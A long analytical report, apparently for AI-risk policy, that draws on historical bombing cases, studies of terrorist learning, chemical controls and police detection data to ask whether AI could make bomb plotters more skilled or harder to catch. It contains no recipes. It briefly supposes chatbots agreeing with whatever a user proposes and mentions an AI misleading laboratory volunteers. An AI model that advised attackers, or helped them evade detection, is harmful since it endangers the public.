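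The report's count of 38 deaths in 2025 is a rough ceiling, because it covers explosions of all kinds, including accidents and explosions whose cause investigators couldn't determine. Even if bombers had caused all 38 deaths, the average would be only 0.15 per bombing, well below the 0.4 in the Western terrorism data. The difference is unsurprising, since many of the bombers were probably not trying to kill anyone.

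### What insurgents learned in Afghanistan

Insurgents in Afghanistan set off 36,681 bombs between January 2006 and November 2014, or about 11 a day. Every two days, they set off about as many as American terrorists tried to use in the 16 years of federal cases. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2018) studies these bombs using declassified US military records, which also include 43,420 bombs that security forces found and made safe, and 14,578 discoveries of stored bombs or materials.

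Explosions made up about 39% of the 94,679 events. In the other 61%, security forces got to the bombs or materials first. The records have no separate category for bombs that failed by themselves. The Afghan figure therefore depends on how often security forces found bombs before they exploded, so it doesn't show how many malfunctioned and isn't comparable with the 55% for American terrorists.

Trebbi and colleagues focused on how the figures changed over time. From 2006 to 2014, the United States spent roughly $4 billion a year on research into countermeasures. From 2007 it also allocated $50 billion for vehicles that could better withstand explosions in Iraq and Afghanistan. If insurgents had kept using the same methods, their bombs should have become less effective. Trebbi and colleagues found no such decline after allowing for differences between areas and seasons. One of their models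 showed a slight rise, equivalent to the share of bombs that exploded going from 37% to 40%. When a bomb exploded near Coalition troops, it was about as likely to kill or wound someone in 2014 as in 2006.

This could be because the countermeasures were useless, or because the insurgents improved fast enough to cancel them out. Trebbi and colleagues favour the second explanation, partly because military accounts describe insurgents responding to new equipment with changes that cost them little or nothing. Results for the Afghan police also support it, since the police had few new countermeasures and the bombs used against them became more effective over time. But the evidence for learning is indirect. Trebbi and colleagues tried for more than two years to get detailed data on the countermeasures declassified, without success, so they couldn't test what happened when a particular device arrived.

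Trebbi and colleagues also roughly estimated what the spending achieved. If bombs had become more dangerous to Coalition troops at the same rate as they did for the Afghan police, there would have been 849 more attacks with casualties. They put total spending at $80 billion or more, or about $94 million for each such attack avoided. They call these figures conjectures. Still, flat casualty rates don't prove that the money achieved nothing, because the rates might have risen without it.

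The records also contain a hint that individual skill matters. Bombs were less effective in winter, when nearly all full-time fighters left for Pakistan. Trebbi and colleagues think the most capable bomb-makers left with them. If so, those who stayed did worse despite belonging to the same movement, though winter conditions could explain some of the difference. Trebbi and colleagues (2020) kept the main finding in the journal version.

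A group that sets off 11 bombs a day quickly learns which ones work, and its members can share what they learn. AI might still help such a group, but its members already have a source of advice that a lone attacker lacks. The Afghan results also show that a group can keep up with a much richer opponent, which weakens the case that countermeasures would offset whatever AI adds. They are weak evidence about how likely someone working alone is to succeed in building a first bomb. Some beginners do succeed. Trebbi and colleagues note that the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, had no military background or specialised training.

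### New Orleans and Bondi Beach

Two of the deadliest attacks of 2025 involved home-made bombs, and none of the bombs that the attackers planted or threw exploded.

Early on 1 January 2025, a former US Army soldier inspired by Islamic State drove a truck into a crowd on Bourbon Street in New Orleans. The ramming killed 14 people and injured 57, according to WaterISAC's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the U.S*. Police shot the driver dead after he opened fire. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) identified 74 extremist attacks and disrupted plots in the country that year. The attacks killed 50 people, more than a quarter of them on Bourbon Street.

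Before the ramming, the attacker had left two bombs in coolers in the area. In the official statement reprinted in Bossier Press-Tribune's *FBI/ATF Joint Investigative Update* (2025), the FBI assessed that he intended to set them off with a transmitter that investigators found in the truck. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the bombs did not explode and that bomb technicians made them safe. The FBI's statement did not establish whether he had tried to detonate them before police killed him, so a researcher could reasonably classify the case as one in which the bombs failed or one in which the attacker ran out of time.

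On 14 December 2025 a father and son attacked a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney. Police alleged in a court statement that the pair threw four home-made bombs into the crowd and then began shooting. None of the bombs detonated (The Star, *Homemade bombs thrown before Bondi mass shooting but failed to detonate*, 2025), so the gunfire caused the deaths. Police believe the men had two shotguns and a rifle. Euronews (2025) reported that officers found more devices in the men's car.

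Police shot the father dead, and prosecutors charged the son with 59 offences, including 15 counts of murder. The Royal Commission on Antisemitism and Social Cohesion, an official inquiry, withheld parts of every chapter of its *Interim Report* (2026) from the public, partly to avoid prejudicing the criminal case. Two of the report's nine public recommendations are about guns, and none are about explosives.

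The two attacks killed 29 people, none of them with a bomb. Two failures are too few to show that amateurs' bombs almost never work. If bombing attempts succeeded 55% of the time, two attempts would both fail about one time in five. These attacks also aren't a random sample of bombings, because they became famous for the people the attackers killed by other means.

In both cases, officials thought the bombs could have exploded. An FBI official described the two New Orleans devices as "functional", according to WEIS Radio's *New Orleans attack latest*, while ABC News' *FBI says driver in New Orleans rampage acted alone* reported that others were not. DW reported that a preliminary police analysis found the Bondi pipe bombs "viable". A device that an expert judges capable of exploding may still not explode when the attacker wants it to. The same caution applies to the GAO investigators' finding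 that chatbots had produced feasible attack plans, because someone still has to build the device and then use it successfully.

These attackers killed many people without their bombs, but the bombs would probably have added to the death toll had they worked. Although someone who switches from a gun to a bomb may well kill fewer people, these attackers brought bombs in addition to a truck or guns. An AI system that made bombs more reliable could therefore make some attacks deadlier, even if it led no one to choose a bomb over a gun.

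On average, though, attackers who planned to use several weapons have done less harm than those in firearm incidents overall. START recorded 82 plots and attacks involving several weapons between January 2023 and July 2024, and only 30.5% succeeded. They caused an average of 0.5 deaths and injuries each, compared with about 0.8 for all incidents involving firearms. This may be because a second weapon takes longer to prepare and gives other people more to notice. If so, the decision to build a bomb may have stopped some attackers who would otherwise have gone ahead with a gun.

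## Did attackers fail for lack of instructions or for lack of practice?

Nearly half of the attempted bombings in the US federal cases failed, and so did the bombs thrown at Bondi Beach. A bomber can fail because he has no instructions, because his instructions are wrong or too difficult for him, or because he has never practised what they describe. The reason matters for AI because a chatbot can supply missing instructions and might correct bad ones, but it can't practise for him.

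### Learning to weld from a book

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that people can pass on as text or pictures. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice or from a teacher, and written instructions don't fully convey it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge in the 1950s and later explained it by saying that "we can know more than we can tell."

A welding textbook, for example, can explain how an electric arc melts metal, which settings suit which thickness of steel, and what protective clothing to wear. A student could learn all of it, pass a written exam and still produce a weak, lumpy joint. The student also has to move at a steady speed, keep a steady distance from the metal, and notice from the look of the molten metal and the sound of the arc when something is going wrong. An instructor standing nearby can tell the student to slow down at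 the moment it helps.

Some of what the book leaves out could be put into words. The author may have omitted it because every welder knows it, or because it depends on the student's particular machine. Anyone who knows welding and is willing to answer questions could fill those gaps, even by telephone. The rest is skill of hand and eye, which the student can learn only by welding.

### Kenney's argument

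Michael Kenney, a political scientist then at Pennsylvania State University, doubted the view, held by many officials and journalists, that the internet had replaced the Afghan camps American forces drove al-Qaeda from in 2001. In 2007 he interviewed 88 people in Britain and Spain, including police and intelligence officials, journalists, Islamic activists and some current or former militants. *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* (Kenney, 2008) uses two ancient Greek words to describe what terrorists need to know. Techne is abstract technical knowledge that fits into a manual or a lecture, and mētis is the practical know-how and cunning that people develop by doing things themselves in a particular place.

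Mētis overlaps with tacit knowledge, but Kenney distinguishes the two. Mētis includes knowing how to rent a flat in a foreign city, which a local could explain in writing. Two of the men al-Qaeda first chose as pilots for the 11 September attacks had fought in Bosnia and trained in Afghanistan, but that experience had not prepared them for California, where they struggled to find somewhere to live and never learned to fly.

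Kenney starts by observing that instructions were plentiful. *The Internet* (Stenersen, 2008) describes a popular online collection of about 300 Arabic documents, totaling some 10,000 pages. Its web page had received more than 390,000 visits by April 2007.

Kenney then argues that instructions aren't enough, because building a bomb or moving about unnoticed also takes mētis. Shooting does too, to a lesser degree. A former US counter-terrorism official told him that no matter how much you're taught about a pistol in a classroom, "you still have to go to the range." Kenney noticed that the officials who called terrorism easy tended to be thinking of shootings, while those who called it hard were thinking of bombs.

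Text and video convey mētis poorly, so people have to learn it through practice or from someone experienced. Both were scarce in Western Europe. Reaching a camp in Pakistan was difficult and risky, and practising at home could attract the police. Kenney (2010) concluded in *Beyond the Internet* that the internet was good for spreading techne, ideology and religious material but of limited value for learning operational skill. Few people who relied on it alone would become capable attackers.

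The claim that instructions aren't enough needs the most scrutiny, because much of Kenney's support for it comes from officials' opinions and analogies. One former police official compared building a bomb from internet instructions to assembling furniture for the first time. But most people do eventually assemble the furniture, so the comparison supports a weaker conclusion than Kenney wants. Kenney himself writes that difficult doesn't mean impossible.

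Kenney's own evidence also suggests a rival explanation, that attackers failed because their instructions were bad. He showed several online manuals to an explosives expert who had advised the British and American governments, and the expert judged most of the contents useless. A bomber who followed a bad manual and failed may have lacked practice, but he certainly lacked correct instructions. Kenney argues that a novice can't tell good instructions from bad, while anyone who can probably doesn't need the manual. That is plausible, but it makes the failures of internet-taught bombers poor evidence about practice, because they might have done better with a good manual or with an adviser who could pick one out.

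### Attackers who trained and attackers who didn't

In June 2007 two men, a doctor and an engineer, left car bombs in London's West End and then drove a burning car into Glasgow Airport. None of the bombs worked, and the only person who died was one of the attackers. Kenney attributes the failure to a lack of experience and expertise. The men were educated, determined and able to read anything they liked, so a shortage of information is an unlikely cause.

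The London bombers of 7 July 2005 also seem to fit the argument. Two of the four had been to Pakistan, where they are believed to have received some instruction in bomb-making. But Kenney gives more weight to the practical knowledge of Britain they already had, which he says no camp could have taught. They had lived there for years, spoke English naturally and could get what they needed without attracting attention.

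Madrid is a weaker test. The men who bombed trains there in March 2004 had downloaded a jihadist manual, but Stenersen doubts that it had much influence on the attack. They got commercial explosives from a former miner, through contacts in the drug trade, and so avoided making their own, which Kenney's sources considered the hardest task. A would-be gunman who hires a gunsmith likewise avoids having to make the weapon himself.

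Both groups were also careless. In an interview summarised in the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn* (2009), Kenney described "sheer sloppiness" in the planning and execution of the two attacks. Both attacks still killed passengers, but in Madrid the mistakes helped investigators find the group within weeks, before it could carry out the other bombings it had planned. Poor skills may therefore do more to shorten a campaign than to prevent its first attack.

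Training didn't guarantee success. On 21 July 2005, two weeks after the first London attack, four men tried to set off bombs on three Underground trains and a bus. The bombs failed and nobody died, although prosecutors said the group's leader had trained in Pakistan months earlier. In May 2010 a man left a car bomb in Times Square in New York, and it also failed. He told the court that the Pakistani Taliban had taught him to make bombs.

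| Attack | Training abroad | Result of the bombs |
|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma City, 1995 | None known | 168 killed |
| London, 7 July 2005 | Two of the four bombers | 52 killed |
| London, 21 July 2005 | The leader, according to prosecutors | Failed |
| London and Glasgow, 2007 | None known | Failed |
| Times Square, 2010 | Yes | Failed |
| Oslo, 2011 | None known | 8 killed |
| Boston, 2013 | None established | 3 killed |

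In this table the attackers without foreign training did better, but the table covers some of the best-known bombings of the period, and self-taught bombers usually become well known only if they succeed. A fuller count shows the opposite. Of 106 known jihadist plots in Western countries between 1990 and 2010, 49 included someone with training or combat experience abroad. About 29% of those 49 reached the point of an attack and 16% killed someone, compared with 18% and 7% of the other 57.

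On these numbers, plots with a trained member were about twice as likely to kill someone. The evidence is thin, because the percentages are based on eight deadly plots against four. If training made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance more than one time in ten. Some of the plots without a trained member also involved undercover informants, and a plot the police help run has almost no chance of killing anyone. Trained plotters may also have been more committed and better connected to begin with.

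Attackers described as "trained" may also have had very little training. In 2004, British police broke up a plot to set off large bombs around London. Two of the men later convicted had reportedly received two days of bomb-making instruction in Pakistan. A witness at their trial said that trainees at one camp fired only a couple of shots each, on the last day, to avoid alerting the neighbours. The failures of 21 July and Times Square are therefore compatible with Kenney's view, since those men may have had a teacher but hardly any practice. But this view is difficult to test if every trained man who fails is counted as having practised too little.

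Jihadists seem to have thought real training worth the trouble. Nesser's *How did Europe's Global Jihadis Obtain Training for their Militant Causes?* (2008) found that those in Europe still sought military-style training in combat zones despite the difficulties and risks. This shows they valued going, though not necessarily for the lessons. A former police official told Kenney that two of the 7 July bombers had set out to fight in Afghanistan, until someone they met in Pakistan suggested they go home and attack there.

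### How the IRA learned

Unlike most of these men, the Provisional IRA had time to learn from its mistakes, because it fought for about three decades to end British rule in Northern Ireland. The early mistakes killed many of its members. In June 1970 a bomb that IRA men were making in a house in Londonderry exploded, killing three of them and two young daughters of the man who lived there. By the mid-1990s the organisation had lost about 120 members to premature explosions and accidental shootings, according to The Independent.

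The Irish News' *What was the Provisional Irish Republican Army (PIRA)?* (2023) puts the IRA's total dead at 294, so accidents with its own weapons caused roughly two in five of those deaths. Between 8,000 and 10,000 people belonged to the organisation over the whole campaign, so these accidents killed 1.2% to 1.5% of its members. The risk for those who handled bombs must have been much higher.

An organisation of that size could lose a bomb-maker and carry on, and the survivors could tell others what had gone wrong. Kenney contrasts this with the 7 July attack, in which the same four men built the bombs, scouted the targets and died, so whatever they had learned about making a working bomb was lost. A former London police officer told him that the IRA had passed on information mostly through one-to-one contact and had been wary of using the internet for it. Afghan insurgents had the same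 advantage.

It is harder to say how much the IRA's skill improved. The Independent describes own goals as a regular feature of the 1970s, which suggests that they became rarer. But the organisation also shrank, from a peak of about 1,500 members in the mid-1970s to between 600 and 800 activists and helpers, and a smaller group has fewer accidents. Taylor and Horgan (1997), in *The provisional Irish republican army*, wrote that its tactics had evolved remarkably and that its attacks had become more discriminate since the 1970s. They link that change partly to the electoral rise of Sinn Féin, the IRA's political ally, for which civilian deaths were a liability, so some of the apparent growth in competence was a change of aim.

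The IRA's history supports Kenney's view that practice matters, but it also shows that practice leads to serious accidents. A lone attacker can't learn this way, because his first serious accident is likely to end his efforts. Advice that prevented some of those accidents would help him more than it would help an organisation that could survive them.

### People who taught themselves

The strongest evidence against Kenney comes from people who succeeded without a teacher. The brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013 killed three people and injured more than 260. At the younger brother's trial, prosecutors said the pair had used instructions from an online al-Qaeda magazine. In an earlier filing, prosecutors had argued that the brothers would have found it difficult to build such bombs without training or help from others, but nobody has publicly identified a helper. If nobody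 helped them, two amateurs succeeded using magazine instructions, which Kenney considered unlikely.

Kenney knew of similar cases in Casablanca in 2003 and Cairo in 2005, where bombers reportedly worked from instructions they had found online. He replied that such devices appeared to do limited damage and that the bombers might have practised first. His reply is convincing for Cairo, where the bomb killed three people besides the bomber, but not for Casablanca, where the attackers killed 33.

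Stenersen's 2013 study, *'Bomb-making for Beginners'*, adds the Oklahoma City bomber and the Norwegian who attacked Oslo and Utøya. Both men taught themselves, but they did more than read a manual and build a bomb. The Oklahoma City bomber experimented on an abandoned farm. The Norwegian wrote that he had spent 200 hours over two weeks finding and studying instructions, and then two months making the explosives. Stenersen concludes that success took unusual motivation, patience and intelligence. These cases are good evidence that a bomber can succeed without a teacher, but much weaker evidence that he can succeed without practice.

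The Norwegian's account also gives a rough idea of how much time AI might have saved him. He reported two weeks of reading and two months of practical work, so a chatbot that eliminated the reading would have let him finish about a fifth sooner. Any larger saving would have had to come from the practical work. His figures come from his own manifesto, in which he had reason to exaggerate his diligence, and they leave out years of other preparation. Still, they suggest that finding the information was the smaller part of the job for someone this capable.

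It may matter that neither man was a jihadist. Extreme-right offenders have been more likely than jihadists to learn online. Jihadists in the 2000s could hope to reach a camp in Pakistan, an option extreme-right attackers didn't have. Kenney studied a movement that had an alternative to self-teaching, so he may have underestimated how well people teach themselves when they have no alternative. But nobody knows how many people tried to teach themselves and gave up.

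### Teaching at a distance

Kenney and Stenersen agree that online training had produced little by the late 2000s, but disagree about why. Kenney suggests that al-Qaeda made little use of the internet for training because it is a poor way to teach operational skills. Stenersen thinks that nobody had seriously tried. In 2008 she found no organised effort by al-Qaeda's leaders to train followers online, and called the internet a "pre-school of jihad" where people learned the basics before going elsewhere for real training. The self-appointed experts who answered questions on jihadist forums seemed to have little or no field experience. By 2013 she was arguing that the threat from individuals would grow if jihadist groups taught online as systematically as commercial distance-learning courses. She noted that education research finds good online teaching can match classroom teaching.

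The disagreement affects how much AI could help attackers. If Kenney is right, a chatbot is another source of text and will have the same limits as the manuals. If Stenersen is right, people using the manuals lacked an instructor, and a chatbot could fill that role.

Stenersen's best evidence is an explosives course for beginners that ran on a jihadist forum in April and May 2011. An assistant posted ten lessons on behalf of an anonymous "professor", set homework and answered questions. By November the thread had more than 19,000 views. Only 58 members posted in it, nine of them regularly, and six submitted answers to the exam. After two weeks the assistant announced that the professor had lost his internet access. Two weeks later the assistant vanished too, and the course stopped.

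The course's six exam answers from 19,000 views may make it look less successful than it was, because views aren't people, some of the teaching may have happened in private messages, and forum members knew that intelligence agencies were probably watching. The course is mostly evidence that human instructors were scarce and unreliable. Stenersen considers this the main weakness of all such courses, since each depended on one or a few people who weren't always available.

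In 2004 and 2005, the three members of a would-be cell in Ohio downloaded videos and manuals, and one of them knew of an online training course, but they still asked a former special forces soldier to train them. He was working undercover for the FBI, and a court convicted all three in 2008. Stenersen takes their request as a sign that they couldn't absorb the material on their own. They may also have wanted a leader or companionship.

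Later plotters had mentors who guided them remotely. In July 2016 a man blew himself up outside a music festival in Ansbach, Germany, injuring 15 people. German officials said he had been exchanging messages with someone until just before the explosion. In 2017 two brothers in Sydney tried to get a bomb onto an airliner. An Islamic State contact abroad directed them and arranged for parts to be mailed to them. The bomb never got onto the aircraft, and police arrested the brothers about two weeks later. Even the 7 July London bombers may have had similar help. According to evidence at the inquest, their leader received a series of calls from Pakistan in the months before the attack, and police suspected that the callers were guiding him.

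These cases prove that a mentor can guide a novice remotely, but not that remote guidance works well. The Ansbach bomber killed only himself, and the Sydney brothers received parts as well as advice, so advice alone didn't get them as far as the airport.

### What a mentor supplies that a manual does not

A British intelligence analyst told Kenney that an attacker needs "someone who can help you translate the recipe into action." Part of that help is answering questions. A manual's writer has to guess what readers won't understand, while a mentor can explain a step in different ways and fit the answer to what the learner has in front of him. Stenersen thinks interactive courses matter most to less dedicated people, who would never do months of research alone. Often their greatest difficulty is knowing where to start. A chatbot willing to answer could do this part of the job at least as well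 as the 2011 instructors, and would still be available after a month.

A mentor also corrects mistakes, including those of judgement. In 2001 an American member of al-Qaeda proposed building a nuclear bomb from instructions he had found on the internet. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the September 11 attacks, told him to carry out a conventional attack instead because it was more likely to work. An AI system might also correct a user's choice of plan, which a manual cannot do, unless it was inclined to agree with whatever the user proposed.

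Correcting practical work is harder. A welding instructor sees a bad joint as it forms, but a remote adviser depends on what the learner notices and reports. Models can now interpret photographs, which only partly solves this problem because a beginner doesn't know what to photograph. Some errors with explosives also kill the person who makes them, so no one can correct that person afterward. The advice can also be wrong, as when an AI misled laboratory volunteers about their equipment.

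Confidence could matter as much as information. Someone who doubts he can build a bomb may never try, but a mentor's reassurance can persuade him to. If AI reassures people in the same way, the number of attempts could rise even if the success rate stays the same. Some of the new attackers would be overconfident and would fail, injure themselves or be caught, while others would get further than they would have alone.

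Human mentors have also given plotters money, parts, religious approval and the feeling that somebody is counting on them. A chatbot can't mail parts, and a conversation with one probably creates less obligation than a promise to a comrade. But looking for a human mentor is dangerous for a plotter, as the three men in Ohio discovered. If some future plotters no longer feel the need to look for one, the police will lose one way of finding them.

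AI could therefore replace a good part of what a distant mentor does, and it would most help someone who has a manual and many questions but no contacts. It would help someone like the Norwegian much less, because he could answer most of his own questions. Both would still have to do the practical work, which takes materials, a place to use them and weeks without arousing suspicion.

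## How far do materials, time and the risk of arrest limit attackers?

A would-be bomber with perfect instructions still needs chemicals, months of free time and some luck in not being reported by the people around him. AI advice supplies none of these, though it could change how much of each he needs. The evidence on these limits is uneven, because researchers have counted the plots that police stop but nobody has managed to count the attacks that a ban on chemicals prevents.

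### Controlling the chemicals

Precursors are difficult to control because farmers, hobbyists and manufacturers use them for ordinary purposes. Governments therefore focus on who buys them, and in what strength and quantity. A ban stops the general public, but not businesses, from buying a product. Under a licensing system, private buyers must first apply for a permit, and officials can check their background and ask why they need the product. Under a registry, they only have to show identification and sign for the purchase. Governments can combine any of these measures with training for shop staff and reporting of suspicious sales, thefts and losses.

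The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, compared these options in *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018). A ban ranked first for keeping chemicals from attackers but last for tracking suspicious behaviour, because it leaves no sales to record. Licensing ranked first for information because officials vet each applicant. A registry never beat licensing on any benefit, though it caused the public the smallest loss of sales and use. The study's committee could only rank the options because it lacked the data to estimate how many bombings each would prevent. It left warning labels out of every option, partly for fear that a label might teach buyers something they didn't know.

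The European Union has tried bans, licences and registries. A law that took effect in 2014 banned sales to the public by default but let each country choose licences or a registry instead, according to the National Academies. Countries chose differently and didn't recognise one another's permits. Regulation 2019/1148, which replaced that law in February 2021, dropped the registry option, so members of the public can now buy only with a licence, and only where their country offers one. Sellers must check that business customers have a trade-related need for the product, and must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. The regulation also covers online marketplaces.

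### Do the controls prevent bombings?

According to the National Academies, preliminary findings suggested that European controls had reduced the amount of explosive precursors on the market and made it easier for the authorities to investigate suspicious incidents. These findings are encouraging, but they don't show that fewer bombs went off. The UK government's impact assessment, *Explosive Precursors IA*, gives the best estimate of the policy's monetary benefit as "NK" (not known).

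Better record-keeping wouldn't fully solve this problem. If a country has no bombings for a year, the controls may have worked, the country may have been lucky, or the attackers may have chosen something else. A change from five bombings a year to four, or from four to five, is also hard to tell from chance.

The clearest evidence that attackers adapt comes from Northern Ireland, where the authorities restricted individual chemicals and the IRA changed its tactics and kept causing as much damage as before. The National Academies concluded that controls should cover many chemicals together. But the IRA had hundreds of members and decades to experiment. A lone amateur who can't buy what his instructions call for may give up, so controls that failed against the IRA could still work against him.

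He may also pick another weapon, which the National Academies call displacement, or substitution. They warn that a control could make matters worse if terrorists turn to something more damaging, and they cite recent attacks with knives, guns and vehicles as examples of the alternatives. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, adds that vehicle and gun attacks need relatively little technical sophistication and already achieve much of what terrorists want. Since gun attacks in Western countries have killed more people on average than bombings, a ban on precursors could in principle lead to more deaths where guns are easy to buy. That is less likely in Britain or Germany, where many people who give up on a bomb would have to settle for a knife or a car, though the New Orleans attack showed that a car is also a serious threat.

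The controls are still useful. They slow attackers down, force them to deal with sellers who may report them, and probably deter some of the less committed. They may also make technical advice more valuable, because someone who can't get the usual ingredients has more to work out. AI could therefore weaken the controls by providing that advice, though this would be harder if the controls covered many chemicals instead of one.

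### What the Oslo bombing cost in time

Anders Breivik, the Norwegian who attacked Oslo and Utøya, is the best-documented example of how long one man may need to prepare an attack. In 2012, the court that convicted him and the 22 July Commission, Norway's official inquiry, reconstructed his preparations. He had moved back in with his mother in 2006 and drifted away from most of his friends. He had no regular job and lived on savings, then on credit. In 2009 he registered a company that he later presented as a farming business. He spent part of 2010 acquiring guns, and in May 2011 he moved to a rented farm north of Oslo, where he lived alone for the eleven weeks before the attack.

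He registered the company at least two years before the bombing. A chatbot might have shortened the two weeks he spent on instructions, but it wouldn't have paid his rent or made the isolation easier to bear. Few people could arrange their lives around such a project, and even fewer would want to.

The time he needed also gave the authorities a chance to find him. The National Academies note that he bought a precursor by posing as a farmer. The EU's later checks on business customers address such purchases. Months before the attack, Norwegian customs gave the Police Security Service a list of people who had bought from a Polish chemical supplier, and his name was on it. The commission found that the service could have become aware of him before 22 July, but it had no grounds for saying that the service could and should have averted the attacks. His purchase was small, and many people on the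 list had innocent reasons to buy.

A longer plot gives others more chances to notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that police have a steady 10% chance each month of discovering a plot. Someone who needs ten months to prepare would then have a 35% chance of remaining undetected. If AI cut the work to eight months, his chance would rise to 43%, even though he had learned nothing about avoiding the police. The real monthly chance varies, because a man reading at home is much less visible than one buying materials or testing a weapon. Saving time on reading therefore reduces the risk of arrest less than saving the same time on practical work, and AI can save the most time on reading.

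The attackers in Halle and Nara also spent more than a year preparing, and nobody stopped them beforehand, so long preparation doesn't reliably lead to arrest when someone works alone.

### How police learn of plots

*Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2010) examined publicly known terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. The project's final report (2011) counts 86 plots that aimed to cause casualties or catastrophic damage to infrastructure. The authorities foiled 68 of them, or 79%. Attackers carried out the other 18, including some in which the weapon failed, such as the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009.

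That share is almost the same as the 80% that Benda and Doctor found for bomb plots between 2009 and 2024, although the two studies define plots differently. Gun plots seem to get further. START's figures for January 2023 to July 2024 imply that about 55% of plots involving firearms ended before anyone attempted an attack. The comparison is loose because START includes many school and workplace plots, but a gap in this direction would make sense if building a bomb takes longer and exposes the plotter to more people.

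Strom and colleagues also recorded the first clue in each of the 68 foiled plots.

| First clue | Plots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Links to known suspects or earlier terrorist activity | 17 | 25% |
| Tip from the public about a specific plot | 12 | 18% |
| Plotter approached an informant or undercover agent | 12 | 18% |
| Investigation of another crime | 12 | 18% |
| Report of suspicious activity | 10 | 15% |
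| Plotter looked for accomplices online | 3 | 4% |
| Plotter threatened the target directly | 2 | 3% |

The clue came from the public in 20 cases, federal law enforcement in 20, state or local police in 15 and intelligence work in only 13. In six cases the police were investigating ordinary matters such as a parole violation or a traffic offence. Linking scattered records in large databases, which politicians often demand after an attack, led to a full investigation in just three cases. Dahl (2011) likewise concluded in *The Plots that Failed* that the authorities disrupt most plots after getting very precise information, usually through ground-level police and domestic intelligence work.

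Plots most often came to light through other people. In 27 of the 68 cases, the first clue was a tip from the public, an approach to an informant or agent, or a search for accomplices online. Stockpiled weapons and materials were never the first clue, although police often found them once they had a reason to search. This counts against relying on reports of suspicious sales to uncover plots, but the period ended before the EU introduced its rules, and better reporting by shops might have changed the result. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026), which concerns biological and toxin attacks, includes unusual purchases among the visible signs that early warning has relied on. In the American cases, such signs mostly confirmed a suspicion that someone had already raised.

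About 10 of the 35 lone plotters carried out an attack, compared with 8 of the 51 groups. With so few cases, chance could explain the difference, but it makes sense that lone plotters would get further, because they have no accomplices who can talk.

Even good clues don't guarantee an arrest. Strom and colleagues found references to clues that could have exposed 7 of the 18 plots that went ahead. Nearly a year before the Columbine school shooting in 1999, police drafted an affidavit to search the home of one of the attackers, who had boasted online about building bombs, but they never carried out the search.

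### Plots missing from the count, and plots that informants helped create

The estimate that about 80% of plots are foiled covers only the plots that researchers know about. It leaves out successes that intelligence agencies keep secret, which would raise the share, and plotters who gave up quietly, who would lower it. Neither the police nor a faulty weapon stopped the plotters who gave up, which shows that other obstacles also matter.

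The share of plots foiled also depends on what the police look for. Strom and colleagues left out more than 135 small attacks on property by animal-rights and environmental groups, none of which the authorities had foiled. Including 135 of them would cut the foiled share from 79% to about 31%. They had good reasons to leave them out, since these attackers weren't trying to hurt anyone and the police gave such cases low priority. But the contrast suggests that the police foil a high share of deadly plots because they put a lot of effort into it, and that the share could fall if they did less.

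The journalist Trevor Aaronson argues in *The Terror Factory* that many defendants in FBI terrorism cases could not have done significant harm alone, and that informants gave them the idea, the means and the opportunity. If a plot would never have existed without an informant, its failure isn't evidence that the police stopped an attack.

This criticism affects the number of real plots more than the share that police foil. If the FBI had created all 12 plots in which someone approached an informant or agent, the authorities would still have foiled 56 of the other 74, or 76%. If informants had created half of all the foiled plots, the share among the rest would be 65%. The police would remain the main obstacle for known plots, but the country would have faced far fewer of them.

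An alleged plot in California shows how hard it can be to classify a single case. In December 2025 the FBI arrested four people in the desert, where they had allegedly gone to make and test bombs. According to the criminal complaint, they planned to attack two companies at midnight on New Year's Eve. In *Anatomy of a Foiled Plot*, an analysis for the security firm TorchStone Global, Stewart (2025) reports that the group had called for violence on its public Instagram account and that the FBI sent in a paid informant. The complaint alleges that on 26 November the informant received a handwritten plan that required five people. The group had enough people after another suspect and an undercover FBI employee agreed to join on 7 December.

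On this account, a suspect devised the plan, whereas in some other cases an informant supplied the idea. But the FBI supplied at least one of the people the group needed. Without the FBI, the group might have found another volunteer, gone ahead short-handed or given up. Stewart judges the suspects "far more aspirational than operational", because they knew little about making bombs and failed to vet the people they let in. But he also thinks they might have learned from a first attack. A dataset would record one foiled bomb plot whichever of these possibilities was true.

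### GovAI's two channels

*AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), argues that future AI could make bomb plotters both more skilled and harder to detect. It could make them more skilled by giving them better help than they could otherwise get. It could make them harder to detect by giving them better advice about not getting caught, or by reducing their need to contact other people for support. Most discussion of AI and bombs is about whether a model can give good technical advice, which the report argues leaves out half of the risk.

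GovAI's evidence for the first channel is past plotters who had online mentors. Newer AI systems can do several of the things those mentors did, such as interpreting images, working out why something went wrong and fitting advice to one person's situation. For the second channel, GovAI relies mainly on the large fraction of bomb plots that law enforcement foils. If most plots end in arrest, even a small change in the chance of arrest matters, yet AI companies may be paying it too little attention in their safety tests. A preliminary review of historical cases found precedents for both channels.

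Out of 100 plots like those in the federal bomb cases, about 80 end in arrest, 20 reach an attempt and 11 succeed. If AI raised the success rate of attempts from 55% to 80% and changed nothing else, 16 plots would succeed. If it instead cut the share of plots that police foil from 80% to 70%, without making bombs more reliable, 16 or 17 would succeed. With both changes, 24 would succeed, because more plots would reach an attempt and a larger share of attempts would work.

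This arithmetic favours GovAI's argument, but it probably exaggerates the effect of the second channel. Police are likely to catch the clumsiest plotters first, so the extra plots that escaped arrest would have a lower success rate than 55%. Precedents can't show how large either effect would be.

Whether AI would reduce plotters' contact with others depends on why they make contact. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) notes that every conversation could expose a plotter to informants or surveillance. In the *Building on Clues* data, 24 foiled plots came to light through a public tip or an approach to an informant or agent. If the plotters in half of these cases had consulted only a chatbot and no other clue had emerged, attackers would have carried out 30 of the 86 plots instead of 18.

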